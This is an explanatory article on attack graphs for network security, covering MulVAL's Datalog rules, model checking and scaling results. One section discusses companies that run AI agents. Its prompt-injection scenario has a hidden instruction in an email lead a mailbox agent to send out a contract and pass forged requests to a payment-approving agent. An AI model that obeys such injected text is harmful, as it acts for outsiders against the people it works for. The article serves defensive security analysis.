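# Attack graphs for companies that run autonomous AI agents

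## What an attack graph answers and why AI agents complicate it

An attack graph maps the ways an intruder could combine weaknesses and access rights in a computer network to reach a goal, such as control of a company's database server. Each route through the graph is an attack path, a chain of steps in which each step gives the intruder something a later one needs. Security specialists first drew these graphs by hand, and since the late 1990s researchers have worked on programs that compute them from a description of the network. Companies now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, and these don't fit easily into a method developed for servers, firewalls and software flaws.

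### Why a list of weaknesses is not enough

The usual tool for finding weaknesses is a scanner, a program that inspects machines one at a time and reports the problems on each. Most of these are vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its settings that let someone do things the owner didn't mean to allow. A catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists publicly known software flaws and gives each an identifier that scanners, software makers and administrators can all use.

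Swiler and Phillips (1998), in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, complained that SATAN, a scanner of the time, worked through a "laundry list" of checks, such as whether a Unix machine shared its files with arbitrary other machines or ran an insecure version of the mail program sendmail. It gave the administrator a set of things to fix without showing how they could lead to a break-in or which to fix first. It also could not show that two flaws would do more harm together than either would alone. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik write in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* that intruders typically get into a network by combining exploits (uses of a vulnerability to gain something), and that even well-run networks are open to attack.

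An intruder usually gains privilege, the degree of control that a person or program has over a machine. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing use three levels of privilege, none, user and root, where root means full administrative control. Some flaws give privilege to anyone who can send the machine a message over the network. Others help only someone who already has some access to the machine. These look harmless when no stranger can log in, but an intruder who gets in through another flaw can use them. After taking over one machine, intruders also use its connections to reach others. A firewall will often accept traffic from a company's own web server that it would refuse from the internet.

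### Questions to put to the graph

An administrator may want to know which machines an outsider can reach and by how many routes. It is more useful to know which steps to block, or which security measures to install, so that the outsider cannot reach the goal.

Sheyner and Wing show how this works on a small network. An intruder on the internet wants root on an internal Linux machine to disrupt its database. The outer firewall lets the intruder reach only the company's web server, so every attack must start by exploiting a flaw in the web server software, which gives root on that machine. From there, the intruder uses a badly configured web proxy on the Linux machine to scan the internal network for open ports. The scan reveals a chat program with a flaw that gives user privilege on the Linux machine, and the intruder then exploits a flaw in a local utility to get root.

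An intrusion detection system monitors part of this network and would raise an alarm if the intruder attacked the chat program from the web server. The graph also contains a longer route that avoids the alarm, in which the intruder first takes over an internal Windows machine through a browser flaw, then attacks the chat program from there over an unmonitored part of the network. A scanner cannot report this gap because it depends on the order of the steps and where the intruder launches them from.

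The two researchers then added to the example an outside computer from which an employee works remotely and a way for the intruder to steal that employee's password. The graph grew to 362 states. Removing one of the two ways of stealing the password cut it to 213, and also removing one of the local flaws cut it to 66. An algorithm for finding a small set of steps whose removal blocks every route returned a single step, the port scan through the web proxy, so patching the proxy would empty the graph.

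That answer is striking because the proxy flaw gives an intruder no privilege on any machine, so someone ranking the flaws by the damage each does alone would be unlikely to rank it first. The answer also depends on how Sheyner and Wing modeled the chat program. Their rule for attacking it requires an earlier port scan, because intruders typically notice such a program only after scanning. An intruder who guessed that the program was there would get past the patched proxy. The graph leaves out that attack because it covers only the attacks its rules allow.

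*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005), the paper that introduced the best-known research tool in the field, analysed the centrally managed machines on a working network with seven hundred users. Scans of the workstations found four vulnerabilities. One, in an image-handling library, was open to attack from outside and put users' files at risk, so the administrators patched it. The other three were in the operating system kernel and would help only someone who already had access to the machine. Since only trusted people had that access, the tool reported no further violation of the security policy, and the administrators could leave the three unpatched and avoid restarting machines that had been running for months.

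The same paper describes a simulated attack in several stages. The intruder takes over the web server, then uses its permitted connection to take over the file server, and alters one of the programs that workstations load from there. When an unsuspecting user runs the program, the intruder gains control of the workstation and access to the confidential project plan stored on it. Ou and colleagues moved the web pages onto the web server and changed the firewall to block traffic from that server's zone into the internal network. When they ran the analysis again, it found no policy violations. They could also check the effects of undiscovered flaws by assuming one in each program in turn and looking for violations.

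### From whiteboards to MulVAL

Red teams, specialists who attack a network with its owner's permission, drew the early attack graphs. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing) describes red teams "drawing gigantic attack graphs by hand". Sheyner and Wing reproduce one that a red team at Sandia National Laboratories drew for a military research experiment, as an example of the kind that fills a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. Drawing by hand was slow and prone to error, and *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) put the practical limit at about a hundred nodes.

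In 1998, Swiler and Phillips proposed a program that would generate attack graphs from three inputs: templates of known attacks broken into small steps, a file describing the machines and their connections, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. The program would build the graph by matching the templates against the other two inputs. They expected that keeping the network description accurate by hand would be tedious enough to limit the system's use, so they wanted software on each machine to report its own configuration.

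Around 2000, researchers turned to model checking, a technique from hardware and software verification. A model checker takes a description of a system, given as states and the permitted moves between them, and a property that should always hold, such as "the intruder never gets root on the database machine". If the property can fail, the checker returns a sequence of moves that breaks it, which is an attack. Ordinary model checkers stop at one such sequence, but in 2002 the Carnegie Mellon group around Sheyner and Wing changed theirs to return all of them. The attack graph can then be defined exactly as L(M) ∖ P, the set of runs in which the intruder succeeds, where L(M) is the set of all possible runs of the model M and P is the set of runs in which the intruder fails.

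The graphs were now guaranteed to include every attack in the model, but size was still a problem. Lippmann and Ingols surveyed the field in March 2005 in *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* and found no system that had analysed a network of more than 20 machines. In the model-checking experiments, adding a fifth machine and a few vulnerabilities had raised the running time from seconds to hours.

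MulVAL, short for "multihost, multistage vulnerability analysis", appeared that summer. It starts from facts about the machines and derives what an attacker could gain, using if-then rules in the logic language Datalog. It can do this without searching through states of the whole network because of an assumption called monotonicity, which is that an attacker never loses an ability once gained. Under that assumption, the order of the steps doesn't matter.

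### What an agent changes

An AI agent acts through tools, which are functions that the language model can call, for example to search a mailbox, query a database or run code. Estimates of how many companies run agents vary with who is asked. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. These are shares of respondents, which are weaker evidence than a count of companies. The British statistics office, ONS, found in June 2026 that about 35 percent of UK businesses with ten or more employees reported using AI of any kind, so the share knowingly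 running agents can be no higher than that.

For an attack graph, what agents are allowed to do matters more than how many there are. *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface* (Palmer, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Sophos says that agents commonly receive privileged access to core systems. Sophos sells protection against such risks, but surveys of the companies themselves also show agents with real authority. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), 56 percent of respondents from organisations that deploy autonomous agents said in August 2026 that they already let some changes to live systems go through with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to allow this within a year. The July figure was 75 percent, and the fall may partly reflect who happened to answer.

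Agents differ from older software in their weakness to prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text placed in an agent's input as an instruction. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trace this to a failure to separate directives from content, which they class among the basic architectural faults that recur across agent products. Patching one program therefore does not eliminate prompt injection the way a patch fixed the flaw in the image library.

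In an imaginary office, an agent manages a shared mailbox. It reads incoming mail, searches older messages for background and sends replies. An outsider who wants to influence it needs only the email address, not an account or a stolen password. The outsider sends a message containing a hidden instruction. If the model follows the instruction, the outsider can use everything the agent can reach, much as the intruder in the earlier example could use the web server. The agent was the target of the attack and now acts for the attacker. It can search the mailbox for a contract and send it out in a reply, or write to a colleague from the company's own address, which the colleague has good reason to trust.

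An attack can go further through delegation, in which a person or an agent passes authority to another agent. The office manager delegated reading and answering mail to the mail agent. Suppose that agent is allowed to pass requests about invoices to an agent in the accounts department that can approve payments. The outsider's instruction may then reach the accounts agent as a request from a colleague, with authority the outsider never had.

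A scanner could check every machine in this office and find nothing to report. The mail server works as intended, and the firewall lets the message in because the business needs to receive mail. Each step leads to the next through permissions that somebody granted on purpose.

Older attack graphs could include steps that someone unknowingly carries out for the attacker. Swiler and Phillips allowed for steps performed by "an unwitting assistant", such as a user who runs a disguised program. In Sheyner and Wing's network, a browser flaw could be exploited only if someone visited a specially made web page, but their rule left out the persuasion and treated the step as always available. That simplification is harder to defend for an agent, because persuading the agent is the whole attack and works only on some attempts. Researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts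 in which a given attack on a model worked in a given test. A graph made of statements that are either true or false has no obvious place for such a number.

Agents also complicate assumptions about who can be trusted. The administrators in the MulVAL study could leave three flaws unpatched because only trusted people used the workstations. That reasoning becomes doubtful when an agent runs code under a trusted person's account and reads text from strangers, even if the account holders are the same. The intruder may also be an agent. Xu and colleagues describe work in which agents build automated chains of attack, so agents can appear in the graph both as components of the network and as attackers.

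Making an attack graph for a company that runs AI agents involves several tasks that build on one another. Analysts must generate the graph from facts and rules, in a reasonable time for a network of the company's size, and check its paths against what an intruder could really do. They must then update it as machines and permissions change. They also have to add the agents, with their tools, accounts and delegated authority, and decide what an attacker that is itself an agent can do. The last task is ranking the paths, because a company can rarely close all of them at once.

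## Building the graph from facts and rules

MulVAL builds an attack graph from facts about a particular network and interaction rules that describe how attacks work in general. Programs collect new facts for each company, but the rules stay the same. There are about twenty rules, according to *A logic-programming approach to network security analysis* (Ou, 2005), the dissertation behind the tool. A logic engine applies the rules to the facts until it can derive nothing new. It records each derivation, and a second program turns the record into a graph.

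### Collecting the facts

A fact is a predicate applied to particular things. For example, the fact `hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)` means that traffic from the internet can reach port 80 on the web server over TCP. The predicate `hacl` is short for "host access control list".

Facts about software flaws come from a scanner on each machine. The original MulVAL used a scanner for the Open Vulnerability Assessment Language (OVAL), in which specialists describe how to recognise a flaw. Ou reproduces the OVAL entry for a flaw in the network analyser Ethereal. The entry checks whether the machine runs Red Hat Linux 9, whether its processor belongs to a certain family and whether its version of Ethereal is older than a given release. If all three are true, the machine has the flaw, and MulVAL turns the scanner's report into a `vulExists` fact that gives the machine, the CVE identifier and the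 program.

The report does not include what an attacker gains from the flaw, so MulVAL takes that from a public database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The database labels each flaw by the damage it does and by whether an attacker can exploit it over a network or needs some access to the machine first. The rules cover flaws that let an attacker gain privilege or crash a program. They leave out flaws that only leak or alter information, because the labels are too vague about which information is affected. In January 2005, Ou and colleagues could use MulVAL to reason about 169 of the 202 Red Hat flaws with OVAL definitions, or 84 percent.

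Most facts about a machine's configuration come from ordinary system commands. The command `netstat` lists the programs that are waiting for network connections but not the accounts they run under, so MulVAL matches the `netstat` output with that of `ps`, which lists running programs with their accounts. For example, the resulting fact `networkService(webServer, httpd, tcp, 80, apache)` means that the program `httpd` runs on the web server under the account `apache` and accepts TCP connections on port 80. Other facts come from file permissions and from the file server's list of shared folders.

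A firewall management tool can produce the `hacl` facts, which summarise the combined effect of firewalls, routers and switches. Without these facts, MulVAL assumes that traffic flows freely between all machines in the same scan report, as Ou and colleagues explain in the 2013 instructions for version 1.1. If one report covers the whole network and the administrator doesn't correct this assumption, the graph will be that of a network with no internal firewalls.

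In the original system, the administrator enters the remaining facts by hand. `hasAccount(sysAdmin, webServer, root)` means that the system administrator has the root account on the web server, and `malicious(attacker)` marks `attacker` as hostile. Other facts record where sensitive data is stored and who may read or change it. Any mistake in these facts or in the scanner's output carries through to the graph.

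### Reading a rule

A Datalog rule has its conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. The `:-` between them means "if", and the commas between conditions mean "and". Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, which can stand for any machine, program or person. Names in lower case are constants, and an underscore matches anything. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) describes the same syntax, and *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) still uses it, for attacks that reach a company through software it gets from others.

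*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) gives this rule for attacking a program over the network. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, states the rule as an English sentence.

| Datalog | English |
|---|---|
| `execCode(Attacker, Host, User) :-` | An attacker can run any code on a machine under a certain account if |
| `networkService(Host, Program, Protocol, Port, User),` | a program runs there under that account and accepts connections on some port, |
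| `vulExists(Host, VulID, Program, remoteExploit, privEscalation),` | the program has a flaw that gives privilege to someone attacking over the network, |
| `netAccess(Attacker, Host, Protocol, Port).` | and the attacker can reach that port. |

Repeated variables tie the conditions together. `Program` occurs twice, so the flaw must be in the program listening on the port. `User` occurs in the conclusion and in the first condition, so the attacker gains the account that the vulnerable program runs under. A flaw in a web server running as `apache` gives the attacker only that account, but the same flaw in a program running as root gives control of the whole machine.

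The rule does not refer to any particular flaw, so when somebody reports a new one, MulVAL needs a new fact but no new rule. The rules change when attack or defence techniques change. For example, some programs hand network input to a separate process that has almost no privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process gains little. Ou accounts for this by adding one condition to the rule, `not privilegeSeparated(Host, Program)`.

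Facts from the input, such as those for `networkService` and `vulExists`, are called primitive. The condition `netAccess` is derived, meaning that another rule has to establish it. One rule does so if the attacker's starting point has a direct connection to the machine, and another if the attacker can already run code on a machine with such a connection. Running code on one machine therefore gives network access to the next, where the attacker may be able to run code too. MulVAL finds long attacks by applying short rules like these repeatedly, so nobody has to describe a whole attack in advance.

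Some flaws work only if the victim does something first, such as opening a web page. Ou's rule for these flaws applies to users whom the administrator has marked `incompetent`, his term for people who don't take precautions. The rule treats the attack as always available against these users, much as Sheyner and Wing did with their browser flaw.

### Two routes to the file server

The 2005 paper simulates an attack across a web server, a file server and a workstation. The 2006 version adds a second way for the attacker to alter files on the file server. Its graph is built from these eleven primitive facts, with the details of each flaw shortened here.

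| Fact | Meaning | Route that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `located(attacker, internet)` | The attacker starts on the internet | Both |
| `hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)` | Internet traffic can reach port 80 on the web server | Both |
| `networkService(webServer, httpd, tcp, 80, apache)` | The web server program listens on that port | Both |
| `vulExists(webServer, httpd)` | That program has a remotely exploitable flaw | Both |
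| `hacl(webServer, fileServer, rpc, 100005)` | The web server can contact the program `mountd` on the file server | `mountd` |
| `networkService(fileServer, mountd, rpc, 100005, root)` | `mountd` runs as root | `mountd` |
| `vulExists(fileServer, mountd)` | `mountd` has a remotely exploitable flaw | `mountd` |
| `fileSystemACL(fileServer, root, write, '/export')` | Root can change files in the shared folder | `mountd` |
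| `hacl(webServer, fileServer, rpc, 100003)` | The web server can contact the file-sharing service | File sharing |
| `nfsExportInfo(fileServer, '/export', write, webServer)` | The web server may change files in the shared folder | File sharing |
| `nfsMounted(workStation, '/usr/local/share', fileServer, '/export', read)` | The workstation loads files from the shared folder | Both |

The attacker is on the internet, and internet traffic can reach port 80 on the web server, so the engine first derives that the attacker can reach that port. All the conditions of the remote-exploit rule now hold for the web server, so the attacker can run code there as `apache`.

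On the `mountd` route, the attacker uses the web server's connection to reach `mountd` on the file server. The remote-exploit rule applies again, and because `mountd` runs as root, the attacker gets root and can change the files in the shared folder.

The file-sharing route does not require a flaw on the file server. The machines share folders through NFS (Network File System), a protocol in which the file server treats requests from any machine on its list as genuine. An attacker who controls the web server can therefore use a program such as NFS Shell to change files in the shared folder directly.

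From there, both routes end the way the 2005 attack did. The workstation loads programs from the shared folder, so the attacker can put a Trojan horse there (a harmful program that looks like the original) and wait for somebody to start it. The last derived fact is the goal, `execCode(attacker, workStation, root)`.

The file-sharing route depends on a setting that the 2006 graph leaves out. In that graph, the attacker only needs to run code on the web server as `apache`. The matching rule in the 2005 paper requires root on the web server, which this attacker never gets, so the route would not exist under that rule. The requirements differ because, according to Ou's dissertation, an NFS server by default accepts requests only from network ports that root alone can open, but an administrator can turn this check off. The dissertation has a separate rule for each case.

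### From a record to a graph

The first version of MulVAL could determine whether an attacker could reach a goal and print individual attack paths as trees. The number of trees can grow exponentially, and it did when Ou and his co-authors tried this on a real network of 20 machines. For the 2006 version, they changed the rules so that the engine keeps a record as it runs.

They added an instruction to the end of every rule to record the derivation. The engine reaches this instruction only after all the rule's conditions have succeeded. Each entry contains the rule's name, the conclusion and the facts that satisfied the conditions. For the first attack in the example, the entry would contain the rule name "remote exploit of a server program", the conclusion that the attacker can run code on the web server, and three facts about the service, the flaw and network access.

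The record has to include every derivation, because a missing one could hide a route. MulVAL runs on XSB, a logic engine that stores each result in a table and reuses it. Without this tabling, an ordinary system for Prolog, the larger language that includes Datalog, would run forever on some sets of rules. For example, an attacker with root can change files, and an attacker who can change files can plant a Trojan horse and get root. XSB detects when a query repeats one it has already started, so it avoids the endless loop and finds all the answers.

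A second program then goes through the record one entry at a time. For each entry, it creates a node for the derivation, finds or creates nodes for the conclusion and each of the reasons, and links them. Because the program reuses nodes, the graph has only one node for running code on the web server, even though both routes depend on it.

Ou and colleagues define the result exactly. With their symbols simplified, a logical attack graph consists of a set P of primitive fact nodes, a set D of derived fact nodes, a set R of derivation nodes, a set of links E, a labelling L and a goal G, which is one of the nodes in D. The links satisfy

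E ⊂ (D × R) ∪ (R × (P ∪ D)).

A link runs either from a derived fact to a derivation that supports it or from a derivation to one of the facts it used, so the arrows point from the goal back towards its causes. The label on a fact node is its statement, and the label on a derivation node is its rule. For every derivation node, the statement "if all the facts the derivation used hold, then the fact it supports holds" must be a case of that rule, with particular names in place of the variables.

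A derivation node needs all of the facts below it. A derived fact needs only one of the derivations below it, and primitive facts need no support because they come from the input. The three-machine graph has eleven primitive facts, seven derived facts and eight derivations. There is one more derivation than there are derived facts because changing files in the shared folder has two. The whole graph comes down to a short formula:

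goal = S ∧ (M ∨ F)

S stands for the five facts that both routes need, M for the four that only the `mountd` route needs, and F for the two that only the file-sharing route needs. The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

Patching `mountd` removes the fact about its flaw, which the derivation of root access on the file server requires. Nothing else in the published graph supports that conclusion, so it is removed too. The attacker can still change the shared folder, because the file-sharing derivation is intact. Six of the seven derived facts remain, including the goal. Patching the web server program instead would leave only one, the attacker's ability to reach port 80. The firewall change from the 2005 paper would close both routes by removing both `hacl` facts between the web server and the file server.

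The drawing can still mislead readers. The Trojan-horse rule in the 2006 paper gives an attacker root on any machine where they can change files. If MulVAL applied this rule to the file server after the patch, the attacker could still get root there by changing the shared folder through file sharing. The published drawing has no such link. Ou and colleagues use the link as an example of a loop and call it meaningless because the attacker would already need root to change the files. That overlooks the file-sharing route in their own example. They propose a test for useless links, in which a program removes the conclusion from the graph and checks whether the reason for it still follows from the rest. By that test the link should stay, because the attacker can change the files through file sharing without having root. They left programming the test for future work.

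### What monotonicity buys

The formula for the goal contains "and" and "or" but no "not", so the logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a fact can give the attacker more abilities but never fewer. Ammann and colleagues had explicitly made the same assumption about attacks in 2002.

Assuming monotonicity saves a great deal of work. A network with n properties that can each be true or false has up to 2ⁿ possible states, and a method that tracks whole states may have to examine a large share of them. It also has to treat the same steps in a different order as a different path. Under monotonicity, a program can mark each property as true when the attacker first achieves it and never revisit it. Ammann and colleagues compared the two approaches on a published example with five machines. The model checker's graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links, while their method needed at most 229 nodes, one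 for each property.

MulVAL benefits in the same way. Its most demanding rule moves an attacker from one machine to another, and it has to consider every pair of machines. For N machines, the number of derivations and the size of the graph therefore grow no faster than N². This limit does not cover the running time in practice.

Real attacks do sometimes take away an option the attacker had. Ammann and colleagues discuss port forwarding, in which an intruder relays traffic through a machine the target trusts. This uses up a port on the machine in the middle, so the intruder can't then use that port against another target. They argue that a clever intruder would switch the port back and forth, so treating it as always available does little harm. In another attack they consider, the intruder patches the flaw used to get in, which shuts out other intruders but not the one already inside.

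Their evidence for the assumption is modest. Their laboratory had spent over a year encoding attacks from training courses for penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, and every attack fitted the assumption at least as well as these two. They call this "hardly a guarantee". They also leave out the possibility that somebody catches the intruder.

In their 2006 paper, Ou and colleagues argue more broadly that a logical attack graph shows why an attack is possible, whereas a graph of network states shows how it unfolds. They say almost every attack has its root cause in how the system is configured, even when the intruder loses something during the attack. If a formula of configuration facts can express that cause, the graph can include the attack without detailing how it proceeds. They had not encountered a case where omitting those details caused a problem.

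This is a good argument for a tool meant to find settings to change. An administrator who wants to close the file-sharing route needs to know that the web server can write to the shared folder, and the order of the intruder's commands does not affect the repair. The argument is weaker for judging whether an intruder could finish an attack unnoticed. In Sheyner and Wing's network, one route set off an alarm and a longer one avoided it. MulVAL's rules could derive both routes, but they cannot end the attack when the alarm goes off.

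### What the rules cannot express

An attacker can crash a file server, but then nobody can run a Trojan horse from it. Ou uses this case to show why adding "not" to a rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a rule lets a victim run the Trojan horse if the attacker has installed it and the server has not crashed. In Datalog, "not crashed" would mean that the attacker has no way to crash the server. An attacker who could crash it but chooses not to would fail the condition, so the graph would leave out a real attack.

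Ou drops the condition and assumes that the attacker leaves the server running. This gives the right answer unless the attacker has to crash the server to install the Trojan horse, in which case the graph includes an attack that can't work. Ou accepts such errors on the side of caution in several rules because doing so keeps the rules simple and leaves the administrator to judge whether a path is realistic.

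A similar problem arises when an attack needs a setting to be off and the attacker can turn it off. Datalog cannot withdraw the fact that the setting was on. Ou handles this by adding a predicate that means "the setting is off or the attacker can turn it off", with a rule for each possibility. Someone has to spot each such case and write the extra rules.

Timing is a harder limit, because a derived fact has no time attached to it. The dissertation concludes that the approach cannot handle constraints on when steps happen or attacks that depend in a general way on losing abilities. Model checking can handle both. The `hacl` facts record where a connection starts and ends but not the parts of the network it passes through, so the rules cannot derive who could eavesdrop on it. The facts also don't cover an attacker who forges the source address of a message.

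Some rules can safely use negation. If a rule requires that a program does not use a certain option, the engine only has to check that the input contains no fact saying the program uses it. MulVAL also needs negation to check the company's policy, because a violation is an access that the attacker can get but the policy does not allow. Rules with negation remain quick to evaluate as long as no predicate depends on its own negation, directly or through other rules.

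Saha (2008), in *Extending Logical Attack Graphs for Efficient Vulnerability Analysis*, points out that MulVAL records a derivation only when a rule succeeds. If a conclusion depends on something *not* being true, the graph can show that condition but not why it holds. This matters little when the policy is a plain list of permissions, but it matters more when the operating system works out permissions from its own rules. On Windows XP, for example, a file can have a list of entries that allow or deny access, and an entry that allows access counts only if no earlier one denies it. An administrator who sees that the policy forbids some access would want to know which entry was responsible.

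Saha's extension records failures as well as successes. A conclusion fails only if every rule that could establish it fails, and a rule fails if any of its conditions fails. The graph can therefore show the causes of a refusal as well as those of a successful attack. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes the same limitation and Saha's solution, and still lists MulVAL and its extensions as a popular choice.

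Saha's extension still has the problem that Ou found with the crashed file server. In one of Saha's own examples, an attack needs a certain service to be running, but the attacker could also crash that service. Under the example's rules, the service counts as stopped whenever the attacker is able to crash it. The graph would therefore rule out the attack and give a reason, even though the attacker could leave the service running.

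## How large a network the method can handle

A program that builds an attack graph has to derive what the attacker can gain and store the resulting graph. If someone wants to see the attacks one by one, it must also list every path. Whether attack graphs scale depends on which of these three tasks is meant, because the computing resources they need grow at very different rates. In 2006, MulVAL could derive and store a graph for a thousand simulated machines on a desktop computer, although its older program for listing paths had run into exponential growth on a real network of only 20 machines.

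### Graphs whose nodes are whole network states

In a model checker's attack graph, each node describes the state of the entire network at one point in an attack. Suppose an attacker can exploit ten flaws in any order. Each flaw is either used or unused, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states, with 5,120 steps between them. An eleventh flaw doubles the number of states, and with fifty flaws there are more than a thousand trillion.

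Ou and colleagues tried the Carnegie Mellon model-checking tool on a network of 10 machines with five flaws each. It took about 15 minutes to produce a graph with 10 million links. The graph was far below the theoretical size limit because the intruder cannot reach every possible state, but they still found such graphs too large for real networks. They also compared the tool with MulVAL on small, fully connected networks. The model checker's running time grew exponentially, while MulVAL finished too quickly to show a trend. The model checker ran on a computer with a slower processor and a quarter of the memory, which affects the running times but not the exponential growth.

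More hardware helps only up to a point. In *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, Li and Hale (2025) spread the work over several computers in a university cluster. They modelled a network of 150 computers, a fifth of them vulnerable, in which an attacker has to take over a server before attacking the workstations behind it. The graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 links and took up 13.5 GB.

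A simple layout would give exactly this number of states. A server with two vulnerable workstations behind it has five possible states: the attacker controls nothing, only the server, the server and the first workstation, the server and the second workstation, or all three computers. A server with one vulnerable workstation behind it has three. Nine groups of the larger kind and one of the smaller have 5⁹ × 3 = 5,859,375 possible states but only 29 vulnerable computers. A logical attack graph would need one node for control of each of those computers, plus nodes for network access and for the derivations.

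With 40 threads on each of two cluster computers, the job took 136.62 seconds, including 65.65 seconds to explore the states and 69.47 to merge the two partial graphs. Adding a third and a fourth computer made the job slower because each had to send its partial graph to the first for merging. The cluster also spread the memory load, which Li and Hale consider a benefit in itself. But if every independent flaw doubles the graph, doubling the hardware makes room for only one more flaw.

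### Graphs made of single statements

MulVAL avoids this multiplication because each node holds a single statement. The rule that sets the limit on its graphs lets an attacker use one machine to reach another:

```
netAccess(Attacker, H2, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(Attacker, H1, _User),
    hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port).
```

`H1` and `H2` can each stand for any of the N machines, which is why the limit on derivations and graph size is N². The other variables do not take more values as the network grows. Doubling the number of machines can make the graph four times as large, but adding one machine to a large network makes the graph only slightly larger.

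The running time has the same bound only if looking something up in a table takes the same time whatever the table's size. The logic engine uses tables to match facts, and the graph builder uses one to check whether a node already exists. The builder's table came from a standard C++ library, and its look-up time grows with the logarithm of its size, which raises the bound for building the graph to N² log N. On fully connected networks, the time Ou and colleagues measured grew faster than N² but slower than N³. They expected a better table to bring it close to N².

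The largest test had 1,000 simulated machines, each able to reach every other on all ports. It ran on a computer with a 3.2 GHz processor and used nearly all of the computer's 1 GB of memory. Full connection was the most demanding of the four layouts tested. In a star, where every connection runs through one central machine, adding machines did not change the number of derived facts, because the only attack went from the attacker to the central machine and then to the target.

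The number of machines can be a poor guide to how long the analysis takes. The MulVAL extension in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* also needs facts about the software packages on each machine and how they were built. In tests on generated data, a network of 3,000 machines took 53 seconds to analyse with 39,000 different packages and 13 minutes with 183,000. The largest test, with 15,000 machines and 100 million statements, took 4 hours and 46 minutes on a computer with 32 GB of memory. The program used only one processor thread. To speed it up, the researchers suggest running parts of the analysis in parallel, or analysing each package separately and storing the results for reuse.

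### Listing every path

A small graph can contain a very large number of paths. If an attack has 20 stages and the attacker can choose between two machines at each, the graph has only 40 machines but 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths.

A program can answer many questions without listing every attack. For example, it can tell from the graph alone whether an attacker can reach the goal, or could still reach it after the administrator patches `mountd`. A method that scores or compares whole attacks does have to list them, which takes more computation. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026) describes a program that turns attack graphs into attack trees, which are diagrams that break a goal down into the steps that could achieve it. The program lists feasible paths, so the computation it needs depends on the number of paths as well as the size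 of the graph. In one example, keeping only the part of the graph that concerned the target reduced it from 42 nodes and 56 links to 9 nodes and 10 links without changing the best attack. The researchers did not measure how much time or memory this saved.

### Real networks and simulated ones

The best evidence from real networks comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005) tried their tool NetSPA on three working networks of 200 to 3,400 computers, one at a military site and two at the laboratory. Each analysis took a few minutes. Scanners had typically found hundreds of computers with flaws, and NetSPA usually narrowed these down to fewer than ten that an outsider could use to reach others. Checking those few by hand turned up incorrect firewall rules, servers that needed patches,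 and flaws the scanners had reported by mistake.

For larger networks, the group relied on simulations because real data would have been harder to get and publish. Most administrators insisted on analysis at their own site and did not allow the release of the graphs. The largest simulation had 128,000 machines and took about 65 minutes, but it had no firewalls, and the attacker could take over only 5 percent of the machines. On a similar network of 10,000 machines, raising that share from 5 to 100 percent increased the total time from 77 seconds to almost 23 minutes.

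The group also simulated a company with five sites, each behind its own firewall. The table gives the times in seconds. The totals include loading the data and writing the results.

| Simulated company | Machines | Finding which machines can connect | Building the graph | Working out recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 firewall rules, 10 open ports per machine | 8,085 | 216 | 13 | 128 | 407 |
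| 2,000 firewall rules, 30 open ports per machine | 8,085 | 8,570 | 33 | 135 | 8,850 |
| 50 firewall rules, 10 open ports per machine | 40,085 | 1,643 | 325 | 3,428 | 5,786 |

The additional firewall rules and open ports made the analysis of 8,085 machines more than twenty times slower. Nearly all of the extra time went into finding which machines could connect to which. Building the graph took 33 seconds out of almost two and a half hours. MulVAL receives the connection information as `hacl` facts. Ou and colleagues generated those facts directly for their simulations, so their measurements leave out this step, which can take most of the time on a network with complicated firewalls.

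NetSPA's graphs can also grow much like a list of paths, because they may repeat a machine on each route that leads to it. In one example, two firewalls each protect a group of six machines. Through each firewall, the attacker can take over three machines directly, and from any of these the other three in the group. The graph branches three ways four times in a row, so it has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 nodes for 12 machines, not counting the attacker's own. Lippmann and colleagues call this a "firewall explosion".

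One remedy is to merge machines that the attacker could take over equally well from every machine they already control. In a simulation with 1,027 machines, this reduced the graph from 18,403 nodes to 5 and the time to build it from about 37 seconds to less than a tenth of a second. Grouping can also make a graph easier to read, which helps when choosing what to fix. However, the smaller graph no longer shows which machine in a group makes the next step possible, so it can't be used to give advice about individual machines in that group.

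A year later, Ingols, Lippmann and Piwowarski (2006) introduced another type, the multiple-prerequisite graph, which grows almost in proportion to the size of a typical network. Their program processed simulated networks of more than 50,000 machines in under four minutes. They also tried it on a working network of more than 250 machines, where it helped find a previously unknown configuration error. The method can therefore plausibly handle a large company's network, but the evidence above a few thousand machines comes from networks that the researchers designed.

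### Cutting the input with intrusion alerts

A program can also save time by leaving out flaws that seem unlikely to matter. Alerts from intrusion detection systems can show which flaws attackers are using. In *SoK*, Agiollo, Lazzeretti and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 papers that combine such systems with attack graphs. In 46 of them, researchers used the alerts to build the graph.

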